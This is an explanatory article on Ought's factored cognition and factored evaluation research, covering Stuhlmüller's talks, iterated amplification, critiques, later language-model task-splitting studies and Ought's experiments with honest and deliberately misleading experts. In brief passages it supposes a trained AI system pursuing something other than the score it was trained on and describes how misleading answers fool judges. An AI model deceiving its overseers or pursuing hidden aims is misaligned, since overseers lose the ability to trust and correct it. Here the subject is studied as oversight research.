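# Andreas Stuhlmüller on delegating open-ended thinking: factored cognition, Ought's experiments and Elicit

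## Why is open-ended thinking hard to delegate, and what did Stuhlmüller propose?

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that set out to make machine learning useful for questions without easily checked answers. Before that, he did research at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended a $525,000 grant to Ought while it was still new, and Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), added his own grant.

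Ought's main project in those years was factored cognition. Ought (2018) described it as exploring whether people can answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each handled by someone who does not know the big picture. By the middle of 2018, Ought had two prototype programs and had tested them only in informal experiments with single users. After 2019 it moved on to Elicit, which it first built to help forecasters.

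In June 2019, Stuhlmüller described the problem behind this work in a talk at EA Global, "Delegating open-ended cognitive work". EA Global is a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Stuhlmüller later commented that he had not reviewed the published transcript and probably endorsed his annotated slides more, so the transcript's exact wording deserves less weight than its argument.

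### Experts who care only about their score

Someone who wears glasses wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. A good answer would consider both the medical facts, such as possible complications, and what this person cares about. The experts who could help include people with medical knowledge, strangers on the internet and perhaps machine learning systems. But suppose, Stuhlmüller said, that these experts don't care about the person asking, only about the score that person gives their answer. For a human expert the score might be a payment, and for a machine learning system it is the reward signal in training. Can the asker arrange things so that these experts try to be as helpful as one who did care?

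He called this a mechanism design problem, after the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a result somebody else wants. In framing it this way, he set aside the complications specific to human experts, who know different things and want things besides money, and those specific to machines, such as what data to collect and what can go wrong in training. He focused on what the two cases share.

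Many tasks don't raise this problem because their results are easy to check. Winning a game of Go, raising a company's revenue and persuading someone to buy a book are closed tasks of this kind. Stuhlmüller contrasted them with open-ended tasks, such as designing a great board game, increasing the value a company creates for the world and finding a book that helps someone. Some closed and open-ended tasks are very similar. A bookseller can count the day's sales by evening, but it is harder to tell whether a book helped its reader. Much of the difficulty in open-ended work is figuring out what doing well would mean. A great board game should be fun, and perhaps it should also help people get on with each other, but someone then has to work out what that means.

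Paying for results, the obvious remedy, is hard to apply when the results come late and are difficult to judge. Stuhlmüller tested it on the question of which charitable causes to support. The effects of a health programme can take ten years or longer to appear, and even then people have to interpret them. Scoring the reasoning behind a recommendation is also hard, because the asker went to experts who know more, and someone who could check every step would hardly have needed them. The asker therefore has to find something else to check.

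Part of Stuhlmüller's case for caring about delegation concerns human experts. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party acts for another whose interests differ. Suppose a funder pays a university to find the best way to treat cancer. The researchers work on related things, but they also want to look impressive because that helps them get papers and citations. Stuhlmüller thought that if nobody solves this problem for human experts, the world will carry on more or less as it does now.

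Stuhlmüller expected the stakes to grow for machine learning. In 2019, he thought it could solve only problems with a clear metric, and such metrics are proxies for what people want. His example was Facebook, whose feed maximises the attention users spend on it rather than the value they get from it. He thought this was perhaps somewhat bad at present, but that the gap between the proxy and the real aim could become quite large in the long run. He was at least as interested in the potential benefits. Machine learning had made huge progress in about five years on tasks like generating realistic faces, and he thought similar progress on a question like which causes to support would let people do far more thinking about it than anyone had so far.

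### Factored evaluation

Stuhlmüller's proposal starts from the fact that answers to some questions are easy to evaluate. If someone asks two experts whether to have surgery, one might reply that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and the other that over ten years the operation will save more money and time than it takes. Both answers sound sensible, and the asker cannot tell which is better. But suppose the question is which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the surgery discuss. If one expert lists appearance, cost and the risk of complications, and the other lists fraud and cancer risk, the asker can check both answers against the posts. The asker can also check an answer about which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions.

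Factored evaluation is Stuhlmüller's scheme for getting from questions like these to the big one. It splits up the judgment of which answer is better:

1. A judge, who knows little about the subject, faces a question and two competing answers.
2. If the judge can tell which answer is better, the judge picks it and the procedure stops.
3. If not, the judge asks a sub-question that would help to tell them apart, and the experts supply two competing answers to that as well.
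4. A judge settles this smaller comparison by the same procedure, with further sub-questions if need be, and the winning answer goes back up.
5. With enough of these answers in hand, the first judge picks.

In Ought's experiments, a different person judged each comparison, so no judge had to hold the whole dispute in mind. The expert's score depends on winning, which depends on giving an answer that holds up under this kind of questioning. If judges choose well on the small questions, experts have reason to answer those honestly. Judges can then rely on those answers to decide slightly larger questions, and so on up to the question about the surgery.

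The experts still produce their answers in whatever way they like. Until March 2019 Ought had concentrated on factored generation, in which participants split the task into sub-tasks and combine the results into an answer. Four months after the talk, Ought gave several reasons for the change. Where experts can already produce good answers, there is no need to reproduce their ability through small sub-tasks. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Comparing answers also provides a reward for training a machine learning system, whereas a demonstration of good work doesn't show how much worse a slightly different piece of work would be. Sudoku is a somewhat favorable example, though, because anyone who knows the rules can check a solution in a minute or two, and advice about surgery has no such rules.

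### Project Habakkuk

To try the scheme on people, Ought needed a gap in knowledge between the judge and the experts, and it made one artificially. The experts read a long text and the judge did not. Stuhlmüller's example was the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. (It was, he remarked, a terrible plan.)

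The judge has to decide whether, according to the article, the project could have worked. One answer is that it could not, because the approach had fundamental problems. The other is that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The two answers are about equally plausible to someone who has never heard of pykrete.

So the judge asks for the best argument for preferring one answer to the other. The reply is that *MythBusters*, a science television show, proved that a boat can be built out of pykrete, which supports the view that the project could have worked. The judge then asks how strong this argument is and again gets two answers, one saying that it is strong and the other that there are claims that refute it. This comparison is still too big to settle directly, so the judge turns to one of those claims, that the *MythBusters* team did not think pykrete would work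 at scale. The judge first asks whether the claim would refute the argument if it were true. If the answer is yes, the judge then asks whether the claim is true.

At this point the two answers are quotations from the article. In one, the team concludes, among other things, that pykrete is bulletproof. In the other, the team has built a small boat but doubts that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. A reader can pick the second without knowing anything about shipbuilding.

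The answers then travel back up. The claim is true and it refutes the argument, so the argument is weak, and the answer that relied on it has lost its support. That last inference is less secure than the rest, because refuting one argument for an answer does not show that the answer is false. The refutation counts for a lot only if the argument was the best one available. The judge has an expert's word for that, but a rival expert may dispute it, and settling it may require further sub-questions.

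An audience member asked how the experts were supposed to be motivated to give the right answer. Stuhlmüller replied that Ought told one expert to read the article and be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the other to trick the judge with an answer that seemed plausible but that anyone who had read the whole article would see was clearly wrong. Ought rewarded the second expert for succeeding but did not yet reward the honest one for winning. Stuhlmüller said it should do so in the long run, but for the time being Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing".

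The talk began with experts who care only about their score, but in the experiments one of the two experts is told to be honest. The experiments can therefore test whether judges recognise an honest answer when someone is trying hard to fool them, but not whether the prospect of a reward would make a selfish expert honest. It seems reasonable to start with the judges, since rewards can hardly encourage honesty if judges cannot spot it. However, in the machine learning case Stuhlmüller had in mind, both answers would be samples from a language model in training, and both might be bad.

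### What the argument needs

Stuhlmüller spoke of bootstrapping from good incentives on small questions to good incentives on large ones. This can be spelled out as an argument by induction. A judge can settle some comparisons by looking, and others if given the right answers to smaller questions. Suppose that every hard comparison breaks down, after finitely many steps, into comparisons a judge can settle by looking, and that judges make no mistakes. Then the better answer always wins the original comparison, and an expert who wants a high score has no better strategy than to give that answer.

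Hard comparisons may not break down like this. The questions about Project Habakkuk end in quotations, which can be checked against the article. Questions about eye surgery might end in a clinical trial. Anyone can check which factors the trial's report mentions, but it is harder to judge whether the researchers ran the trial well and whether its patients resemble the person asking. Near the top is the question of what to decide, given how the options compare on each factor. The answer depends on how much this person minds a small risk of lasting damage. Stuhlmüller said that one can break this question down too, but he did not work through it.

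The reading experiments could not have helped much here. They preserved the gap in knowledge between judge and expert, but not the difficulty of saying what a good answer is, which was how Stuhlmüller had defined open-ended work. He knew the experiments were a model situation and wanted to move on to more subjective questions and wider gaps in knowledge, with experts who had read an entire book, had access to Google, or knew physics when the judge knew none.

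The other worry is that mistakes can build up. Suppose, for illustration, that judges get one comparison in twenty wrong, independently of each other, and that the top answer depends on getting twenty comparisons right. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If three judges vote on each comparison, the error rate per comparison falls to about 0.7% and the chance of a correct result rises to about 86%. By October 2019 Ought had concluded that even skilled participants make avoidable mistakes, and was looking into this kind of voting. It had also found that the trees of sub-questions grow very large, which creates more chances for error. Voting works well against random slips but much less well against an answer that an expert has designed to mislead, since whatever fools one judge may well fool all three.

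Stuhlmüller considered it a good starting point to assume that experts only maximise their score, but he expected that "in the end, we will have to assume more than that", and he doubted that one can treat an expert as a black box. The assumption underrates most human experts, who care at least a little about giving sound advice. It may also be too generous to machines, since a trained system might not pursue the score its developers trained it on. Stuhlmüller alluded to alignment failures that stem from the nature of machine learning training but did not go into detail.

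Stuhlmüller acknowledged that much was still unknown, including which questions the mechanism reliably works for, "if any". Ought had needed roughly six months to arrive at an experiment that was relevant to this at all. He hoped to get relatively conclusive evidence over the next year or so on whether the scheme can work for limited sets of questions. That hope proved optimistic, as Ought ended the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and judged the method "brittle in its current form". Wei Dai, commenting on the forum LessWrong under Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), thought that the reported experiments "do not seem very conclusive".

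## Can hard reasoning be split among people who each see only a small part?

Factored evaluation grew out of a broader question that Stuhlmüller had put to alignment researchers in April and May 2018, a year before the EA Global talk. He gave several versions of a presentation on Ought's main project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He said that most people then working towards general AI trained their systems to succeed at tasks and had only indirect control over how the systems reached their decisions, which made it hard to be confident about what such a system was trying to do. He wanted to build systems out of reasoning steps that people endorse, so that a bad outcome could only result from a series of steps that people had found acceptable. He thought this was far from a guarantee but a much better starting point.

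For this to work, people have to write down their thinking in pieces small enough for a machine to learn from. It isn't obvious that hard thinking can be broken up this way.

### Workspaces, budgets and pointers

In Stuhlmüller's design, each person gets a workspace with one question and can reply, write notes, or ask a sub-question. A different person takes up each sub-question in a new workspace and may ask further sub-questions, which creates a tree of workspaces. Each workspace has a budget that the person divides among the sub-questions, so the tree can't grow without limit.

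Each person spends only a short time on a workspace, perhaps 15 minutes, and sees nothing of the other workspaces except the question that came in and the answers that come back. The time limit is meant to ensure that whatever the group knows is in the workspaces, where a machine learning system could learn from it. Someone who works on a problem for a month builds up an understanding that never appears in any record, but there is little chance of that in 15 minutes.

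One of his examples was a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation of an unknown quantity from upper and lower bounds on its components. Suppose someone has to estimate how many haircuts the hairdressers in a city of one million people give in a year, and has a budget of four further workspaces. The tree might look like this:

| Question in the workspace | Sub-questions | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| How many haircuts do the city's hairdressers give in a year? | Haircuts per person? Share by a hairdresser? | 2.4 to 8.1 million |
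| How many haircuts does a person have in a year? | With short hair? With long hair? | 4 to 9 |
| How many does someone with short hair have? | None | 6 to 13 |
| How many does someone with long hair have? | None | 2 to 5 |
| What share of haircuts does a hairdresser give? | None | 60% to 90% |

The person who thought about long hair did not need to know that there was a city. The person who combined the figures for short and long hair assumed that each applies to half the population. If that assumption is in the notes, anyone who reads the workspace can question it.

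Many questions depend on more text than fits in a message. For example, explaining why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car requires access to the novel. Stuhlmüller therefore let messages contain pointers, which are references to other messages that the recipient can open when needed. A short question can then refer to a book, and a short reply to an essay. Pointers also make much of the work mechanical. To find every chapter that mentions the car, one person can check the first chapter on a list and pass a pointer to the rest of the list to the next person, who does the same.

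### Running a program and finding one

The easiest cases are algorithms. People can multiply two large numbers by splitting the problem into smaller multiplications and adding up the results. They can run any algorithm this way, because the workspaces can carry out the steps of an interpreter for a programming language, which makes the scheme computationally universal. So if a tree of workspaces fails at a problem, Stuhlmüller argued, it fails because the people in it can't come up with the program that would solve it by combining short tasks, not because the tree can't run that program.

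This result is weaker than it may sound, because clerks who follow written rules without understanding them can also run any program, given enough clerks and paper. It shows that people who each see only a small part can carry out a method somebody already has, but not whether they can find the method themselves.

Stuhlmüller thought a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook was a particularly hard case. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier problems and picked up concepts and a feel for what tends to work, but someone who sees the problem for only 15 minutes has none of this. The group would have to replace the reader's intuition with something explicit, and Stuhlmüller said he wasn't sure how. People might start by translating the relevant parts of the book into detailed representations of what each statement means, so that others could later ask whether one statement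 implies another. He acknowledged that this resembled the AI research of earlier decades, which had tried to write knowledge down explicitly and had failed. He hoped for better mainly because he could tolerate absurdly large computations, since he never planned to run them in full.

He also suggested using the tree to look for approaches. Someone could first ask "What approach should we take to this problem?" and then ask another person to carry out the answer. With a larger budget for the first question, the approach might change radically, and people could also ask how best to look for approaches. But somebody with 15 minutes still has to tell a promising approach from a hopeless one, and much of what the textbook reader learned from the earlier chapters was how to do that.

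Stuhlmüller later said his examples had involved a bit of sleight of hand. A Fermi estimate splits up one particular question, but to go far beyond what the person at the top could do alone, people would have to specify general procedures for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which seemed to him harder to get right.

### Amplification and distillation

Even when a problem splits well, the tree can grow too large for people to work through. If everyone asks two sub-questions, a tree that extends ten levels below its root has 2,047 workspaces. At 15 minutes each, that is about 512 hours of work for one answer. Automating nine workspaces in ten would cut that to about 51 hours, but each further level doubles the total. At twenty levels, people would still have to handle about 210,000 workspaces. Stuhlmüller concluded that a machine would have to replace whole branches of the tree at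 once.

Paul Christiano's proposal for doing this is iterated amplification. Amplification makes an agent more capable by letting it ask copies of itself sub-questions, as in the tree of workspaces. Distillation then trains a fast model to give the answers the slow group would have given. In the first round, one person has two others as helpers, and a model learns to answer as the three do together. In the second round, two copies of this model are the helpers. Each stands in for three people, so the answers should match those of a tree of seven workspaces. If one round matches a tree of N workspaces, the next matches a tree of 2N + 1. The tenth round would match a tree of 2,047 and still need only three agents for each answer.

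All this depends on faithful distillation. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model reproduces the answers of its three-agent group 98% of the time, that errors are independent, and that one wrong answer from a helper spoils the result. The second-round model is then right 94% of the time and the fifth-round model 53%. By the tenth round, the chance of a right answer is about one in a billion. Real groups might catch many of these errors, but they would have to catch nearly all of them. Stuhlmüller said that rich domains would require much better machine learning than existed in May 2018, and that some would almost certainly resist efficient distillation even with it.

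He later corrected several points in the presentation. He had described distillation as imitation because that is easier to explain, but he thought it would probably need reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards, to compete with other methods. He also said he had mixed up supervising reasoning steps with supervising answers. The distilled model learns only the tree's answers, because the tree has far too many steps for anyone to write out for the model to copy. This removes some of the original appeal. People endorse the steps in the tree, but the model may reach the same answers another way, and checking this would require tools for looking inside it.

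Finally, he stressed that factored cognition is a research question, not in itself an alignment method. Even if hard thinking can be split up, somebody still has to work out how to use this to train a safe system.

### Christiano's case and Wentworth's objection

Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, also thought of a trained machine learning system as, at best, an expert working for a score. In 2019 he argued for using human experts to find a way of scoring experts that rewards them for revealing what they know, before machines are powerful enough to take part. He thought solving alignment might literally involve training AI systems to replace the people in Ought's experiments. He also expected to learn enough from the experiments to revise the scheme substantially or reject it.

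Someone asked Christiano whether economists had already studied this. He replied that their work on contracts and incentives usually assumes that the person paying can eventually observe the outcome, at least in part or at some cost. He said existing institutions get by because they have experts they trust, someone they trust can follow an expert's explanation, or they can see what works in the long run. He didn't really know of any that do well without at least one of these.

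John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought ordinary working life had already shown how hard it is to split up reasoning. In 2022 he wrote a deliberately one-sided argument against splitting up problems as a route to alignment, and warned readers that it gave his intuitions and not his considered view. He accepted that some problems split well, as in production lines. But he argued that people find it hard to discover good new ways of splitting a problem, and that an alignment plan that depends on splitting everything can fail because of one sub-problem that can't be split. For example, he expected a business owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than an owner who knows what it should achieve working with a lawyer who knows the law. Companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and he saw no good general solution. He also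 cited one of Ought's own experiments, in which people solved programming puzzles in relays.

Wei Dai objected that companies, unlike Christiano's trees, have employees who are expensive and whose interests differ. In economic models of why firms are inefficient, most of the inefficiency would disappear without conflicting interests. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other to be honest but spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks. Most of the negotiating stopped after they agreed that everyone would pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million risk of infection they took on. Even among friends, it takes work to find out how badly an action affects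 someone else. Dai replied that such work matters less in a tree with unlimited free labour.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that developers using copies of one model need to devise a good way of working together only once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth agreed, but said that if so much depended on this, testing it on people should be a high priority. He was less impressed by the argument that a hundred rounds of amplification would approximate 2^100 agents, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. In a tree that large, he also expected some false but persuasive messages to start far down and be accepted at every level above, even if everyone meant well.

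Wentworth seems right that conflicting interests are not the whole problem. An engineer who agreed with him described design teams of ten in which everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the best fix for a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not have done the same work. This is the textbook problem again, in a setting where everyone wants the same result. But the failures of companies are weaker evidence about copies of a model that can repeat a task a thousand times for a few dollars, and by 2025 researchers could test such copies directly.

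### Splitting tasks among language models

The most favourable result comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed beyond that. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, which received only the instructions, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The system made all the moves without an error.

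Voting made this possible. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, the right one gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Suppose the model makes one error per thousand moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves without an error. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so the system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from faulty reasoning and their errors tended to occur together. One move still took 18 votes. Voting therefore resolves the worry about mistakes building up, at least where they are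 mostly random and nobody is trying to mislead the voters.

However, the task came with a known decomposition. Every prompt contained the complete strategy, which Stuhlmüller would call the program: if the last move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues included it because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one.

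They also ran a small experiment in which the agents had to find the split themselves. Some agents proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to what factored cognition needs, but multiplication was Stuhlmüller's easiest example, and schools already teach a way to split it.

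Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested tasks that came without a ready-made split. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team across six sets of tasks, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all. In the centralised team, one agent divided the task, gave the parts to the others and checked their work. In the decentralised team, the agents debated with each other, and the hybrid team did both. The independent agents never communicated, and the system simply joined their outputs together. The results differed greatly between financial analysis and PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game *Minecraft*:

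| Design | Success in financial analysis | Success in PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 57% |
| Centralised team | 63% | 28% |
| Decentralised team | 61% | 33% |
| Hybrid team | 60% | 35% |
| Independent agents | about 55% | 17% |

A question about a merger divides naturally. One agent can read the company's filings while another follows news about regulators and a third examines how the merger would affect operations. In PlanCraft, a set of *Minecraft* tasks, each step depends on the one before. Crafting a wall means looking up the recipe, placing the stones and finishing. The centralised team split this task anyway, assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left a third agent to do the only necessary work. Averaged over all six sets of tasks, working in teams made almost no difference (−0.3%).

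This supports Wentworth's view that finding a good split is the hard part, but it isn't a clean test of factored cognition. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total amount of computation, so every message between agents left less for thinking about the task. That is the right comparison for someone who has to pay for the system, but Stuhlmüller wanted to know whether splitting can work at all with a very large amount of computation, and he had accepted from the start that it would be wasteful. Newer models have also come out since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in the comparison. Better models may find better splits, but splitting is also less necessary for them, since teams tended to bring no benefit once a single agent succeeded at more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

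Coordination still takes extra work in newer systems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that built web applications. Token use per agent (tokens are the units of text that a model processes) was lowest in teams of about eight and rose again in larger teams.

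## What did Ought's experiments with people find?

Ought began with factored generation, and its simplest test was a relay. From September to November 2018, programmers took ten-minute turns at puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually call for a short program. One of the simpler ones asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player saw the problem and any notes and code that earlier players had left. The relay ended when someone's program produced the right answer, which the website could confirm.

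Most relays failed. Ought (2018) reported in December that the 98 people who had signed up had solved four of 40 problems, in 281 attempts that took about 47 hours in total.

Limited time partly explains the low count. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem, and 47 hours over 40 problems averages about 70 minutes each. Many problems therefore got less time than a single programmer might have worked on them. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone either, so Ought found it hard to tell which failures came from splitting up the work.

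But more time did not always help. On one problem, 41 players in a row worked for almost seven hours in total. A mistake in one line of code was still there at the end, probably because it was so hard to find in ten minutes. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. The player said that reading sometimes took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a well-defined job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can write that test without understanding the puzzle, but somebody has to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needs one, and in a relay that person also has only ten minutes.

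Ought tested the tree of workspaces in the same months. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked together online, mostly on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one or two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought came to think it would be better to limit the amount of text going into and out of each workspace, for example to 400 characters.

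These participants came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, and Stuhlmüller acknowledged that the people in Ought's early experiments already knew the research background. He was reluctant to draw conclusions, but said factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the group could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time. He also thought the experiments had probably not yet reached the hard core of the problem.

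### The reading game

Because the trees took so long, Ought introduced oracles, participants who have all the background and unlimited time and who answer some sub-questions directly. If people can obviously split up a sub-question, there is little to learn from watching them do it, so an oracle can answer it instead. The other participants can then spend their time on sub-questions that people may not be able to split up.

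The size of the trees was also one of the reasons Ought switched from generation to evaluation in March 2019. After a few experiments, Ought had concluded that any interesting task needs an extremely large tree, so oracles would have to stand in for whole branches. Somebody then has to choose which branches the group still works through. If an adversary chooses, and wins by finding a question the group can't handle, the experiment has knowledgeable experts, one of whom is trying to make people with little context fail. Ought pointed out that this is already close to factored evaluation.

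The new experiments used a game about album reviews from the music magazine *Pitchfork*. The judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of the album, but could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words. Two experts, one honest and one malicious, had read the whole review and gave competing answers. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started a new game of the same kind with a different judge. The experts could lie about almost everything, but not about what the review said or where in the text a quotation appeared.

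By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges reliably pick the honest answer in this game, and often it could not find out whether they would. The most extreme game ran for more than two months without a decision on the original question. By then it had produced 42 sub-questions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. The rules allow far larger trees. If every judge used all six questions, there would be 258 further comparisons in the first three levels below the original question.

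Ought's remedy was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on one path down the tree, explore only that path, and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Three levels then need three further comparisons. The result is informative about the whole tree only if the experts pick the path on which judges are most likely to go wrong, because without the shortcut a malicious expert could win by fooling a judge anywhere that matters.

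Ought had also expected players to work out for themselves which questions to ask, as people do when they get better at a game. They did find some useful tactics, but many of these worked only for album reviews or exploited the particular rules. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full-time, ideally people who knew some probability and logic. Four of the strategies it had collected by then were:

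- Split each answer into separate claims, and have the experts give evidence for each and argue about how good that evidence is.
- Ask the experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it are likely to mislead.
- Always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the two answers, and then follow it.
- Ask both experts for a complete argument in a standard format at the start, and check the two arguments step by step.

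Ought thought none of these was sufficient on its own. Christiano and William Saunders of Ought suggested asking for a procedure, which is the most general of the four, but the malicious expert can propose one too. The judge then has to recognise a good method for a subject they know nothing about, which may be no easier than recognising a good answer.

### Claims about film reviews

Ought's last study with people, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, came closest to checking a complete argument. Saunders, Stuhlmüller and three colleagues ran it, and Ought published it in January 2020. Experts wrote out a whole argument in advance, and the judges, who no longer asked questions, each checked one step without seeing the rest.

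An expert read a randomly chosen film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false (the expert was at least 90% sure which). One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, even if it was false, with a few subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step, for example by showing that the first expert had taken a line out of context.

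Ought calls the result a claim tree, and tested each tree at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, some judges saw the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

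At least four people estimated how likely each step was to hold, and Ought decided whether the step passed by comparing a chosen percentile of their estimates with a threshold. Suppose four judges think a step is 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% likely to hold. The 25th percentile of these estimates is 17.5%, so the step fails if the threshold is 50%. A claim counted as true only if every step passed. Ought chose this rule because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

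The rule makes it hard for true claims to pass. Suppose an argument has four steps and judges have a 90% chance of assessing each step correctly, independently of the other steps. A true claim with four sound steps then passes about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A false claim with one bad step and three sound ones passes only if the judges miss the bad step and accept the others, which happens about 7% of the time. With eight sound steps, a true claim would pass only about 43% of the time.

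Ought wrote claims about 51 reviews and analyzed the 49 trees with at least four judgments of every step. Of the claims in those trees, 24 were true and 25 false. The judges made 2,722 judgments in all. Without evidence, they could not tell which claims were true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they got 20 out of 51 right.

With evidence they did better. In the table below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all claims they classified correctly. (The counts for depths 0 and 1 include the two trees that Ought otherwise left out.)

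| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

An accuracy of 0.69 is moderately good, given that rejecting every claim would score 0.51. But these figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data. For each depth, it picked the settings with the highest recall among those with a precision above 80%, then reported how well they did on the same trees. The first row of the table shows how much this can help, since judges who had no information still reached perfect precision, based on two accepted claims.

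Other settings give much worse results at depth 2. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, accuracy falls to 0.59 and precision to 0.60. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy is 0.55, and judges accept only a quarter of the true claims. Ought found that settings with both high precision and high accuracy were rare.

The settings matter so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average estimate was above 50% even when the expert had deliberately written a false claim. The best setting at depth 2 compensates for this by using the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so in practice a single sceptical judge can veto a step. Each additional judge is another possible veto, so whether a step passes depends partly on how many people judge it, and Ought did not keep that number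 constant.

Still, I would not put the whole result down to fitting.

When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. If weak steps were unrelated to whether a claim was true, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur less than 1% of the time. Ought didn't fix these cut-offs in advance either, so the true probability is higher, but the judges do seem to have spotted some bad steps.

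### Why the judges went wrong

To find the causes of the errors, Ought reviewed the trees that the judges got wrong with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. The judges had accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

One of the false claims was, in simplified form, that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotations, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Kids and brats could well be in high school, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Several remarks in the review suggest this, including one that a group member is a college graduate. Finding a 200-character quotation that makes this clear is hard, because the evidence is spread over a text that may run to 5,000 characters.

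Someone who sees only the quotations might reasonably think such a claim more than 60% likely, while someone who has read the whole review would put it below 10%. Voting won't help when every judge reasons correctly from the same misleading quotations. This is a more serious problem for factored evaluation than careless judges, because the method is meant to work without anyone reading the whole text.

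In other cases the argument lacked evidence it needed. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the second expert could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation could show that something was missing. Ought listed such overlooked gaps as a reason for eight of the nine errors. It proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, with supporting quotations and further rebuttals, but did not test this.

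Mistakes by the experts, such as making ambiguous claims or unnecessarily specific subclaims, contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. In six cases the evidence was indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotations don't convey the effect. Ought expected larger trees to help with indirect evidence. But under the weakest-link rule, each additional step is another chance to reject a true claim, so larger trees help only if they make the steps sufficiently easier to judge.

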